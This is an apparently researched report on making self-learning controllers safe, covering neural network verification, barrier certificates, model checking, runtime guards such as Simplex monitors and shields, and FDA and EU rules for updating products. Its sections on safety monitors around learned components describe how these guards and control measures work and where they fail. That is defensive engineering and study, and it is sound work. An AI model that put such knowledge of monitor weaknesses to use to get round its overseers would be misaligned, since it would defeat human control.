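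A verifier is itself a program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition results cannot confirm this, because the problem set contains few if any cases with a counterexample and the rules accept a proof unless another tool refutes it. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

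The network in the proof may also differ from the one in the product. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, whereas a device rounds its numbers, and this can change an answer that lies close to a limit. Some designers also simplify a network so that verification tools can process it. For example, one database system used a tree of small networks, each of which chose the next, but the designers of the competition problem based on it trained a single larger network instead. Similarly, if a heating company verified a full-precision model and installed a compressed one, its proof would apply to a different model from the one its customers use.

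### A network inside a physical loop

The competition problems mostly concern one computation by one network. A proof about the whole device has to cover the feedback loop between the controller and the room. Reachability analysis does this by starting with the set of all states the system could be in, bounding the network's output over that set, and using the environment model to calculate a set that contains every possible next state. The system is safe for the period covered if none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

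Each set is usually larger than it needs to be, and the excess can grow. Let $e$ be the difference between the room's temperature and its target, initially at most 1 °C in either direction. Suppose the controller changes the temperature by $u=-0.5e$ at each decision, so that

$$e_{\text{next}}=e+u=0.5e.$$

The difference halves every time. But a verifier that tracks only the ranges of $e$ and $u$ adds a number between −1 and 1 to a number between −0.5 and 0.5. It calculates that the next difference could be as large as 1.5 °C, because the ranges do not record that $u$ always opposes $e$.

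| Decisions | True largest difference | Bound from separate ranges | Bound that keeps the link between $e$ and $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.6 °C |
| 5 | 0.03 °C | 7.6 °C | 0.23 °C |
| 10 | 0.001 °C | 58 °C | 0.20 °C |

For the last column, the verifier describes the controller as $u=-0.5e+r$, where $r$ is an error of at most 0.1. Real tools similarly replace a neural network with a simpler formula and an error margin. In this example, the margin keeps the bound from falling to zero but does no further harm, because the loop shrinks old errors. In a loop that amplifies errors, even a small margin can eventually make the bound useless. The tools can then divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, which multiplies the work.

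Sasaki and colleagues report on an ARCH-COMP competition category, separate from the one for failure-search tools, in which four reachability tools worked on 12 systems with neural controllers. In one, a car must keep a safe distance after the car in front brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons, each car's starting speed is known to within 0.2, and the analysis covers five seconds, or 50 decisions. Another problem covers ten seconds for a small vehicle whose starting position is known to within 0.05. By comparison, the heating controller makes nearly 26,000 decisions in a 90-day winter. Sasaki and colleagues describe the behaviour of networks inside physical systems as a key remaining challenge.

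A proof can cover any number of steps if it identifies a boundary that the system never crosses. In the heating example, let $B(e)=1-e^2$, where $e$ is the difference between the temperature and its target. $B$ is zero or more when the difference is at most 1 °C and negative beyond that. If $B(e)\ge0$ now, the next difference is at most 0.5 °C, so $B$ is at least 0.75 after the next decision. A temperature that starts within 1 °C of its target therefore stays within 1 °C of it for ever. Engineers call $B$ a barrier certificate.

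A proof of safety can be hard to find. A heating system is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous change, such as a room cooling, with sudden switches, such as a burner turning on. Whether a hybrid system can reach a given state is undecidable in general, even when all the equations are linear, which means that no program can answer the question correctly for every such system, however long it runs. Engineers can still prove that a particular system is safe, but they cannot rely on a tool to decide whether another one is.

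### Checking the rules of a smart home

Model checking avoids that problem by reducing a system to a finite number of states and following every possible change between them. It suits the automation rules in a smart home, which people write as explicit conditions.

Suppose an app opens the window above 24 °C, and a simple heating rule runs the burner until the room reaches the household's target. Ten temperature levels, a burner that is on or off, a window that is open or closed, and a household that is home or away give 80 states. The specification requires that the burner never run while the window is open. If the household sets a target of 25 °C, the model checker finds a violation in a few steps: the burner starts, the room passes 24 °C, and the window opens before the burner stops. The checker reports this path, so the household can see which two rules conflict.

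In 2018, Celik, McDaniel and Tan used a tool called Soteria to apply this approach to 65 apps for Samsung's SmartThings platform. They checked 35 properties, and nine of the apps violated at least one. Combinations of apps produced 11 violations that testing each app separately could not have found, because they did not occur with any of the apps alone.

The result depends on which physical effects the modeller included. The model checker finds the window conflict only if its model includes the fact that a burner warms the room. A modeller could leave out links such as Ding and Hu's hidden chains between devices. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of devices, and 40 on/off devices have about a trillion combined states.

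A learned heating controller is also hard to model because it has no rule to write down. The modeller could allow the burner to be on or off at any moment, which would cover any behaviour the controller might learn. But the checker would then report violations that no sensible controller would cause, and the household could not tell which ones to worry about.

### The case for Verified AI, and what a proof has to assume

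A research agenda called Verified AI, first set out in 2016, aims for strong and ideally provable assurance that AI systems meet mathematical requirements. Its supporters can point out that chip designers have long used formal methods routinely and that programmers have found many bugs with them. Supporters also acknowledge that machine learning makes it harder to write the descriptions a proof needs of the system, its environment and its requirements. Much of the agenda concerns ways around this difficulty.

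For devices that process images or sound, the most obvious obstacle is writing the specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The robustness specifications in the competition instead require only that the answer stay the same when the pixels change slightly. This is worth checking because accuracy does not guarantee it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, 2025) recounts how Szegedy and colleagues found that even the most accurate networks could change their answer when an image was altered in ways people could not see. But a network that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post also passes a robustness check.

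Supporters of Verified AI suggest specifying the whole system first. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object without defining what a pedestrian is. If the car takes 40 metres to stop and must leave a 5-metre gap, its vision system must detect a stationary object at least 45 metres away. This replaces a vague requirement with a precise one, but engineers still have to prove that the vision system meets it for real images.

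One approach is to generate the controller's input images with a second network. In a set of competition problems about an aircraft driving along a taxiway, the designers joined the controller to a network that generates camera images from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the surroundings. The verifier can then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The winning tool solved all 60 problems, proving in 59 of them that the controller's output stayed within a set margin of a simpler formula. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a truck parked on the taxiway.

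The heating company doesn't have to deal with images, but its proof still depends on a description of the house. Suppose a house loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree of difference between inside and outside, and the burner supplies up to 8 kilowatts. The burner can then maintain a difference of $8/0.2=40$ degrees, so a controller could provably keep the house at 20 °C when it is −20 °C outside. If an open window doubles the heat loss, the burner can maintain a difference of only 20 degrees. The house cools towards 0 °C and the pipes may freeze, even though every step of the proof was correct, because the proof assumed the lower heat loss.

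If the company widened the environment model to include open windows, it could not prove the specification, because no controller can get more than 8 kilowatts from the burner. Likewise, no one can prove that a car will avoid collisions if the model lets other drivers do anything, because one of them can always hit it. A useful environment model has to exclude some possible events, and the proof does not cover those. Researchers in verified AI propose assigning probabilities to events where the data support it, and calculating which assumptions a proof needs so that a device can check them in use.

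In 2025, the National Academies were more pessimistic. They found it unclear how to specify that an image contains a car, and they described the available robustness proofs as highly restrictive and unable to scale to large, deep networks. As a result, they wrote, verification "is forced to rely on testing". The 2026 results on a network with 138 million parameters weaken the point about scale but do little to answer the point about specifications, since those proofs concern small changes to individual photographs. The conclusion is too strong for a controller with ten readings and a clear temperature limit, because current tools can handle both the specification and the network.

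### A new proof for every new model

A proof about a network's parameters applies only to those parameters. When a heating controller retrains overnight, its parameters change, so the earlier proof does not cover the updated model.

Much of the proof may remain valid if the company divides it into three parts, as slides from the Topos Institute (2025) describe. The first part shows that any controller with a certain property is safe in the given environment, without mentioning a network. The second connects the physical quantities in that property to the numbers the network uses, since a network may receive a temperature as a value between 0 and 1. The third shows that the network has the required property. The slides assign the first part to interactive theorem provers, programs in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step. They describe the third part as infeasible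 in these programs because networks are massive and have no meaningful smaller parts to reason about, so an automatic verifier has to prove it.

With this division, the company needs to repeat only the network part each night. If each of the 100,000 models took the full 116 seconds allowed for the aircraft networks, about 1,100 processors could finish between three and six in the morning. Running 1,500 one-second simulations of each model in the same period would require 14,000. A successful proof would also cover every reading in the stated range.

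This would be a real improvement on nightly testing, but rerunning the network part of the proof would not show whether the environment part still holds. The new model was fitted to new data, perhaps because the household had opened the windows or a sensor had aged, and those same changes may have made the environment part false. A verifier can also try to cover a range of parameters in a single proof, which is one way to get guarantees that still hold after the model learns.

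### Guarantees with a probability attached

When a network is too large for an exact proof, some tools settle for a probability. Ladner and colleagues describe two, NNV and n2v, that can use a method called conformal prediction. In its simplest form, the tool runs the network on $n$ random inputs and gives each output a score for how far it strays from what the tool expected. If the next input comes from the same source, then

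$$\Pr(\text{next score is worse than all } n)\le\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

This holds because, by symmetry, each of the $n+1$ inputs was equally likely to have the worst score. The chance that the newest input has it is therefore at most one in $n+1$. The argument does not depend on the network's size or structure, which is why the method scales well.

To reduce the probability to one in a million, the tool has to run 999,999 random inputs through the network, which would take 17 minutes at 1,000 a second. As in statistical testing, the inputs have to come from the operational profile, and drift invalidates the result. A probabilistic guarantee of this kind is best understood as a well-organised test and should be given the same weight as a test with the same number of samples.

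### AI that writes the proofs

AI reduced the human work in several of these tasks in 2026. For example, two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the competition's second-placed verifier, vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers did not list it among the tools that gave incorrect answers.

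Language models can also search for barrier certificates. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 problems about the stability and safety of physical systems. A language model proposes a certificate and, where necessary, a control formula. A program first tries the proposal on sample states and sends any failure back to the model. It then passes the remaining conditions to automatic solvers. If these run out of time, an AI agent tries to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step.

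In one example, a system has to stay away from a circular danger zone. The model proposed the certificate $1-x_1^2-x_2^2$, which resembles the one for the heating loop. Automatic solvers proved three of the four conditions but timed out on the last, which contained a cosine. The agent's first two Lean proofs had errors, and its third passed. Across the benchmark, the method verified 81 of the 105 problems, 17 percentage points more than single proposals without feedback. The solvers alone would have left 22 of those 81 unproved. The approach handles systems that people have already written as equations, and only 25 of the 105 problems have five or more state variables.

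AI provers are also becoming good at verifying the ordinary software that surrounds every learned model. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 model a set of proof tools and no extra training. It proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements in an established benchmark. The researchers then created harder problems from working programs, where a proof has to account for details such as numbers that grow too large for their storage space. The system proved 1,054 of these 2,000 statements, with up to half an hour for each.

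Such a prover could be useful for the heating controller's 85 °C cut-off, which is short, fixed and critical. However, the harder benchmark leaves out programs that keep information between calls, and much of the software in a connected device does this.

Even when proofs are easier to produce, someone must still decide what to prove. Ganguly and colleagues fix each statement before the prover starts, so that the prover cannot succeed by making it easier to prove. Their guarantee therefore depends on those statements. The guarantee from Cao and colleagues likewise holds only under their stated assumptions about the physical system. If an AI wrote the wrong heat-loss figure for the house into the environment model, Lean would still accept the proof, because it checks the reasoning and cannot check the figure against the real house.

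### Why validation is still necessary

A controller that never turns the burner on satisfies the 85 °C specification. This is easy to prove, but the controller would be useless because it would never heat the room. Adding a minimum room temperature to the specification rules out this controller, but the company cannot use mathematics to determine what the minimum should be.

The proof also concerns the sensor's reading, which may differ from the water's temperature. If the sensor comes loose from the pipe and reads 60 °C while the water is at 95 °C, the software can meet its specification while the boiler overheats. Someone still has to test how sensors come loose, how far they drift, and whether the device reacts in time while running other tasks.

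The company can focus these tests on the assumptions behind a proof, such as the heat loss of 0.2 kilowatts per degree, because it no longer needs to try every combination of readings that the proof covers. It could measure the heat loss in 200 homes during a cold week. If some homes lose heat faster, the company will have to redo every proof that used the figure, even though the controller has not changed.

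## Safety monitors that guard a component which keeps learning

The heating company can avoid repeating its proof every night by basing it on a part that never changes. Engineers put a small fixed program, here called a guard, between the learned model and the burner. The model outputs a burner setting, and the guard either passes it on or overrides it. If the guard can keep the boiler within a limit whatever the model outputs, the proof stays valid however the model's parameters change. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance.

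### A guard for the boiler water

Suppose the water in the boiler must stay at or below 80 °C. The burner warms it by at most 2 °C a minute, the water does not warm while the burner is off, and the sensor is accurate to within 1 °C. Once a minute, the guard reads the sensor and lets the burner run for the next minute only if the reading is 77 °C or less.

The proof has two cases. If the reading is 77 °C or less, the water is at most 78 °C, and a minute of heating can bring it to at most 80 °C. If the reading is higher, the burner stays off and the water gets no warmer. Water that starts at or below 80 °C therefore never exceeds 80 °C. This holds for any learned model, including one that an attacker has altered to always output the full-power command.

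The threshold is the limit minus both the most the water can warm between checks and the largest sensor error, or $80-2-1=77$. The drawback of this margin is that if the sensor reads 1 °C too high, the guard turns the burner off when the water is only just above 76 °C. Checking every ten seconds would allow a threshold of about 78.6 °C, because the water can warm by only a third of a degree between checks.

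Suppose the sensor ages until it reads 4 °C too low. Water at 81 °C then gives a reading of 77 °C, so the guard allows another minute of heating and the water reaches 83 °C. One of the assumptions in the guard's proof is no longer true, even though the guard has not changed and the proof contains no mistake. A threshold of 74 °C would have allowed for this error, but the company would have had to foresee it and accept cooler water in every boiler with a working sensor.

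The proof also assumes that every check happens on time. If the guard's program crashes while the burner is on, nothing turns the burner off. A safer design shuts the burner off automatically unless the guard sends a signal every minute to keep it on.

### Switching controllers, blocking actions and adjusting them

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for replacing controllers while a system is running. A self-learning product replaces its controller while running every time it updates itself. The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller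 to keep the system within its limits. For the boiler, the safe controller keeps the burner off.

A shield blocks individual actions and otherwise leaves the learned controller in charge. Researchers often use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a model of the environment and a safety requirement. A program calculates the risk of every action in every state, and the shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In a simulated grid where the learner could slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed only a few violations. Without a shield, the learner reached a reasonable score but violated the safety requirement throughout training.

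Designers could instead deduct reward whenever the learner breaks a limit. However, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, points out that such penalties do not guarantee that each decision is safe.

Some shields check only the immediate result of an action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. Its learned controller trains on reward alone, with no information about which actions break the limits. One step is enough for the boiler, because turning the burner off is always an option at the next check. On a power grid, an action could pass the check but leave only bad choices afterwards.

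A control barrier function deals with this problem by limiting how quickly a system can approach danger. Let $x$ be the system's state, $u$ the control action, and $h(x)$ a number that is zero or more when the state is safe. If the state changes at the rate $f(x)+g(x)u$, then $h$ is a control barrier function if every safe state has an available action that satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha(h(x)).$$

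The left side of the inequality is the rate at which $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ on the right side is increasing, with $\alpha(0)=0$, so $h$ can fall quickly far from the boundary but must not fall at the boundary. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the guard usually picks the one closest to the proposed action. A barrier certificate, by contrast, shows that one particular controller is safe.

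For a device that acts at intervals, the corresponding condition is

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\gamma\le1.$$

For the boiler, let $h=80-T$, where $T$ is the water temperature, and let $\gamma=0.5$. If the sensor is exact, water at 78 °C may warm by at most 1 °C in the next minute, and water at 79 °C by at most 0.5 °C. As the water approached the limit, a burner that can run at partial power would reduce its output, whereas the simple guard would turn it off.

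### Trials in aircraft, robots and a house

It is harder to find a suitable $h$ for a fast aircraft. A diving plane can still be above its minimum altitude when it is already too late to pull up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a guard for a modified F-16 fighter that repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The plane's state counts as safe if the manoeuvre would work from there without breaking a limit. Near the edge of this safe region, the guard blends the manoeuvre into the pilot's commands:

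$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}.$$

The pilot has almost full control far inside the safe region, and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely at the region's edge. The constant $\beta$ sets how gradually control shifts from one to the other.

Singletary and colleagues ran 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The plane stayed within its altitude and position limits but exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the guard's model describes. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the plane bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. The guard also began intervening well above the minimum altitude. The commands came from a person rather than a learned model, but the proof does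 not depend on their source. The tests show that the design can work on a real aircraft, though 14 are too few to tell us much about how often it would fail.

Other trials show how much a guard can reduce performance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) tested a guard that kept a wheeled robot with a learned controller within 0.9 metres of its planned path. On one path, the monitor never switched controllers, so the robot was almost as fast as with the learned controller alone. On a square path, the monitor switched to the safe controller, which then had to stay in charge for at least 12.45 seconds to prevent rapid switching, which can make a system unstable. The researchers also ran the design on a real robot.

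*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reduced unnecessary emergency braking in simulated driving. Its safety layer used the learned component's lane information to recognise that some falsely reported obstacles were outside the car's lane, so it often eased off the accelerator where an earlier design would have braked hard. Relying on this information makes the safety layer less independent of the learned component, and its safety proof must allow for wrong lane information. The researchers also sent the safety layer's constraints back to the planner, which helped only when the planner reacted in time. In one simulator 29 of 39 runs finished, but in another every run ended early.

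A guard can also improve performance if the learned controller often fails on its own. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without a guard and 19 of 36 with one. The guard's barrier rule was active for about 13 seconds per mission on average. Across all five missions, the guarded controller still failed in almost half of its 180 attempts.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield, a safety monitor that itself learns how the system behaves. Some violations occurred early in training, but the shield prevented all violations in the test environments once its model was accurate. Even after training, the learned controller would have been unsafe without the shield. A company that removed a shield because it had seen no violations could therefore expose customers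 to a dangerous controller.

The self-learning heating controller closely resembles one tested in an occupied house in Indiana for a month in early 2025. The trial is described in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025). The tested controller set a heat pump's target temperature every hour and updated its own parameters every midnight. A fixed rule prevented it from setting a target below 17 °C. The researchers compared the results with data from the same house under a controller with a fixed model and under ordinary thermostat settings.

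| Controller | Average indoor temperature | Energy saved | Energy saved after allowing for cooler rooms | Predicted share of people dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat settings | 19.9 °C | – | – | 7.3% |
| Fixed model | 19.1 °C | 18.1% | 11.3% | 9.9% |
| Model updated every night | 18.3 °C | 20.9% | 8.0% | 13.5% |

The self-updating controller saved the most energy, though the difference from the fixed model could be due to chance. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler. The occupants reported discomfort three times. In two of those cases the house was at 18 °C, which was their own preferred setting for that time and within the 17 °C rule. One parameter in the self-updating model drifted to a value that implied sunshine cools the house, but the 17 °C rule still worked because it did not depend on that parameter.

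The rule limited the target temperature rather than the room's actual temperature, so the house could have become much colder if the heat pump had broken down. The thermostat also used a different sensor from the learned controller and often stopped heating earlier than the controller had planned.

Network and measurement failures interrupted the trial five times, for about a week in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that a lost command can also corrupt what the model learns. If a command is logged as received but never reached the heat pump, the model will learn the wrong effect for that command. They recommend checking the thermostat's actual setting before using the data for training.

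### Checking each update before it takes effect

A guard does not stop the model from getting worse within the permitted limits. The company could therefore also verify each new model and keep using the previous one until the new one passes. By the earlier estimate, checking 100,000 models in three hours would take about 1,100 processors. Reusing parts of the previous night's proofs could reduce that number.

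Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that does this, starting from the division into cases that worked well for the old network. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks. At those rates, the heating company would need about 280 to 450 processors. However, the updated networks in these tests were compressed versions of the originals, and compressed networks behave much like the originals. When the researchers randomly changed every parameter of five image classifiers, the advantage soon disappeared.

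| Change to each parameter | Speed relative to starting afresh |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

Reuse can also speed up several checks of the same network. A verifier can store a proof for the later layers and apply it to any new check whose intermediate values fall within the range the proof covers. If the stored proof covers the second half of the network and applies to 60% of checks, it saves at most 30% of the work, making verification up to 1.43 times as fast, before counting the time spent creating and searching stored proofs. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that the benefit varied widely and that reuse sometimes slowed verification down. Their improved method, which skips reuse when it is unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an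 earlier reuse method.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that records combinations of cases a verifier has ruled out, so that the verifier can skip them in related checks. Retraining can make a ruled-out combination possible, so the company could not simply reuse these results for a new model.

Most small devices could not do this work themselves. Ugare and colleagues used a computer with 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, far more than a microcontroller has. A heating controller could send its new parameters to the company's servers and wait for approval, but waiting is harder for a device that has to adapt within seconds or often loses its connection.

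Another method leaves only a small calculation to the device. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, verify a whole region of possible parameters in advance. Let $\theta'$ be any set of parameters in the region $T$, and let $\phi$ be a measure of error. The region has to satisfy

$$\text{for every }\theta'\in T:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big]\le\delta.$$

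The average error on the original task is then at most $\delta$ for every permitted model. After each update, the device moves its parameters to the nearest point in the region. If the region is a range for each parameter, the device replaces any value outside its range with the nearest permitted one. Even a microcontroller could do this if it had room to store the ranges.

The simple controller's parameter $w$ was 4 in winter and fell to 2 after retraining in spring. With a permitted range of 3.5 to 4.5, the update would stop at 3.5, which would prevent most of the forgetting but also most of the learning. At the next frost, the burner would run at 70% of full power rather than 40%, much closer to the 80% the house needs. But on spring days when 10% is enough, it would run at 17.5%.

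The guarantee also covers only average error, so the model can still fail on a rare freezing night. Because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the average from a finite sample, there is a small chance that the bound is wrong.

### An agenda that combines tests, proofs and guards

Zheng and colleagues propose combining these methods in a Foundation Model Assurance Stack. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as language models. Verifying an entire foundation model is currently impractical, so the researchers would let it suggest actions without giving it unrestricted control.

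Each part of the system would have a contract stating the conditions it assumes and the behavior it guarantees. Engineers would use proofs to derive monitors and safety limits from these contracts. Tests would show where the system fails and help set thresholds that a proof cannot supply, such as how uncertain a camera's output can be before a car slows down. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold based on tests is not a formal guarantee. During operation, a shield would block individual unsafe actions, and a Simplex monitor would switch to a verified safe controller if the contracts' assumptions stopped holding.

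For the boiler, the sensor's contract specifies a maximum error of 1 °C, and the burner's specifies a maximum warming rate of 2 °C a minute. The proof derives the 77 °C threshold from these figures, while tests check whether real sensors and burners meet them. If the company switched to a sensor with a maximum error of 0.5 °C, it would have to test the new sensor but not verify the learned model again, and it could raise the threshold to 77.5 °C.

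Zheng and colleagues hope that an updated learned component would likewise need checking only against its own contract. This would help most when the contract is simple. A model that recognises pedestrians would probably have a statistical contract, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. Checking this contract after each update could again require a huge number of tests.

The proposal is a research agenda rather than a tested system. Its open problems include turning informal requirements into precise ones, combining different kinds of evidence, keeping a certificate valid as a system changes, and making sure that the system's description of its surroundings is accurate. If a car's camera software misses a pedestrian, the car can hit the person even when every later step follows its specification.

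### When guards are not enough

The boiler's guard works because turning the burner off always keeps the water from overheating, but the guard does not keep the house warm. If the sensor gets stuck at 90 °C on a freezing night, the guard will keep the burner off and the pipes may freeze. A heart monitor has no safe fallback, because it can miss an emergency if it stays silent, and people would soon ignore constant alerts.

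A guard that shares a sensor with the learned model can fail at the same time as the model. If the sensor reads 4 °C too low, the model may command more heat when the guard is wrongly allowing it. The guard could check some of its assumptions, for example by raising an alarm if the water warms by more than 2 °C a minute, but this would not reveal a constant error, which leaves the differences between readings unchanged. With a second sensor, the guard could use the higher of the two readings, which would keep the water within its limit as long as one of the sensors reads no more than 1 °C too low. But identical sensors on the same hot pipe may age in the same way, so a mechanical cut-off would be a better backup.

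Some harms are hard to express as a limit. To stop a heart monitor from missing a dangerous rhythm, a guard would have to recognise the rhythm, which is the task the learned model was built for. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components, partly because safety specifications for those components are difficult to write. Their conclusion is too strong for the boiler, which can be proved safe without a specification of the model, but it fits the heart monitor well.

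Comfort is also hard to specify. The studies in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* measure it in different ways, including degrees from the target temperature and the predicted share of dissatisfied people. A guard can enforce whichever definition its designer chooses, but people may still be uncomfortable, as they were in the Indiana house. A limit on water temperature would also not stop the controller from gradually underheating a spare room.

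Guards can interfere with each other even if each works correctly alone. Suppose a second burner with its own guard heats the same water. At a reading of 77 °C, both guards allow heat, and the water can go from 78 °C to 82 °C in a minute. Each guard's proof relies on the water not warming while that guard's burner is off, which is no longer true. The company could lower both thresholds to 75 °C or use one guard for both burners. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes both arrangements, a separate shield for each learner and a central shield that checks the combined actions.

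A central guard is harder to arrange when the devices come from different companies. For example, a ventilation system's guard might open the windows when the air is stale. On a freezing night, the open windows could let out more heat than the burner can supply, and the house could fall below the heating controller's minimum temperature even though both guards worked as designed.

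## How makers and regulators handle products that learn

Guards and nightly checks could make it safer to sell a product that learns in operation, but most makers seem to avoid the problem by selling frozen models or testing updates before release.

### Why few companies let their products learn

*AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 interviews with 26 experts on assessing AI systems that change. Fourteen were technical specialists such as machine-learning engineers, eight were researchers and four were auditors or other assessors. According to the interviewees, most AI systems cannot learn continuously, so people start each round of learning by feeding in new data. Many organisations avoid even that because they fear the new data will make the system unpredictably worse.

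Cost also discourages continuous learning. After each round of learning, assessors often have to recheck the whole system, and the next round may begin before they finish. Monitoring tools were on the market, but interviewees said some cost so much that the AI system would no longer be worth running. The tools also detected unwanted behaviour only after it had occurred.

These interviews took place in late 2022, so the complaints about tools may be out of date. They covered many industries and recorded experts' experience, not the share of products that learn. Some consumer products do learn, such as the Nest thermostat. A badly learned heating schedule is usually less serious than a missed heart rhythm, and a household can correct it by hand.

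One data scientist described a case that a maker of wearables could easily face. A health system that used people's steps to detect certain illnesses did well in testing, but in use it failed on a person whose rare illness affected their movement differently. The developers first suspected a fault in the device sending the data.

### Approving changes in advance

In the US, the maker of a medical device generally needs new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get specified changes authorised in advance. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains how to write one.

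A plan has three parts, which list the intended changes, set out how the maker will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. For example, a heart monitor's plan could cover retraining on new recordings but should not turn the monitor into a device for a different disease.

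Before release, the maker sets the acceptance criteria and explains how it will keep test data separate from training data. When it changes the model, it compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If the new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not install the change. After installing a change, the maker tells users what is different and monitors the device's safety and performance.

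The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may be selling the device illegally. The FDA can then ask a court to stop sales or seize the product.

Plans can also cover changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency says it will consider such plans and suggests that makers limit what the software may change. It also allows for "local" changes, which make devices differ between hospitals or patients. So in principle, a maker could seek authorisation for a heart monitor that retrains every night for its wearer.

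Such a plan would be hard to write. Test recordings from thousands of other patients may not show whether the monitor works for this wearer, who may have only a few recordings with a confirmed diagnosis. The number of models is another difficulty. If the test passes 5% of unacceptable models, and 1,000 of one night's new models are unacceptable, about 50 will go into use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorised plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning".

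*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a more typical use of a plan. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease and does not learn between updates, retrained its model and tested the new version on patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity (how often it detects the disease when present) and specificity (how often it correctly rules the disease out when absent). The maker also had to confirm that, for particular groups of patients, the new version was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

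Few AI-enabled medical devices have predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), though published counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, counts 30 among 295 devices cleared in 2025. The last two counts total 58 plans in two years, more than the 43 reported for all three years, so the researchers probably used different lists or definitions.

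The consultancy's more recent count, Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), found that 12 of that quarter's 86 authorisations (14%) mentioned a plan. A plan can cover manual updates like Fibresolve's, so the share of devices permitted to learn in operation is probably much smaller.

### European rules and their delays

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI safety components in several kinds of product, such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment. Makers must assess a high-risk system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that they can avoid the second assessment by describing a future change in the documents for the first.

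The Act does not specify how detailed this description must be. A maker might write only that "the model retrains every night on the wearer's data", which would cover almost anything the model could become and give an assessor nothing to check. The maker might instead set a permitted range for each parameter and a minimum score on a fixed test, which an assessor could check.

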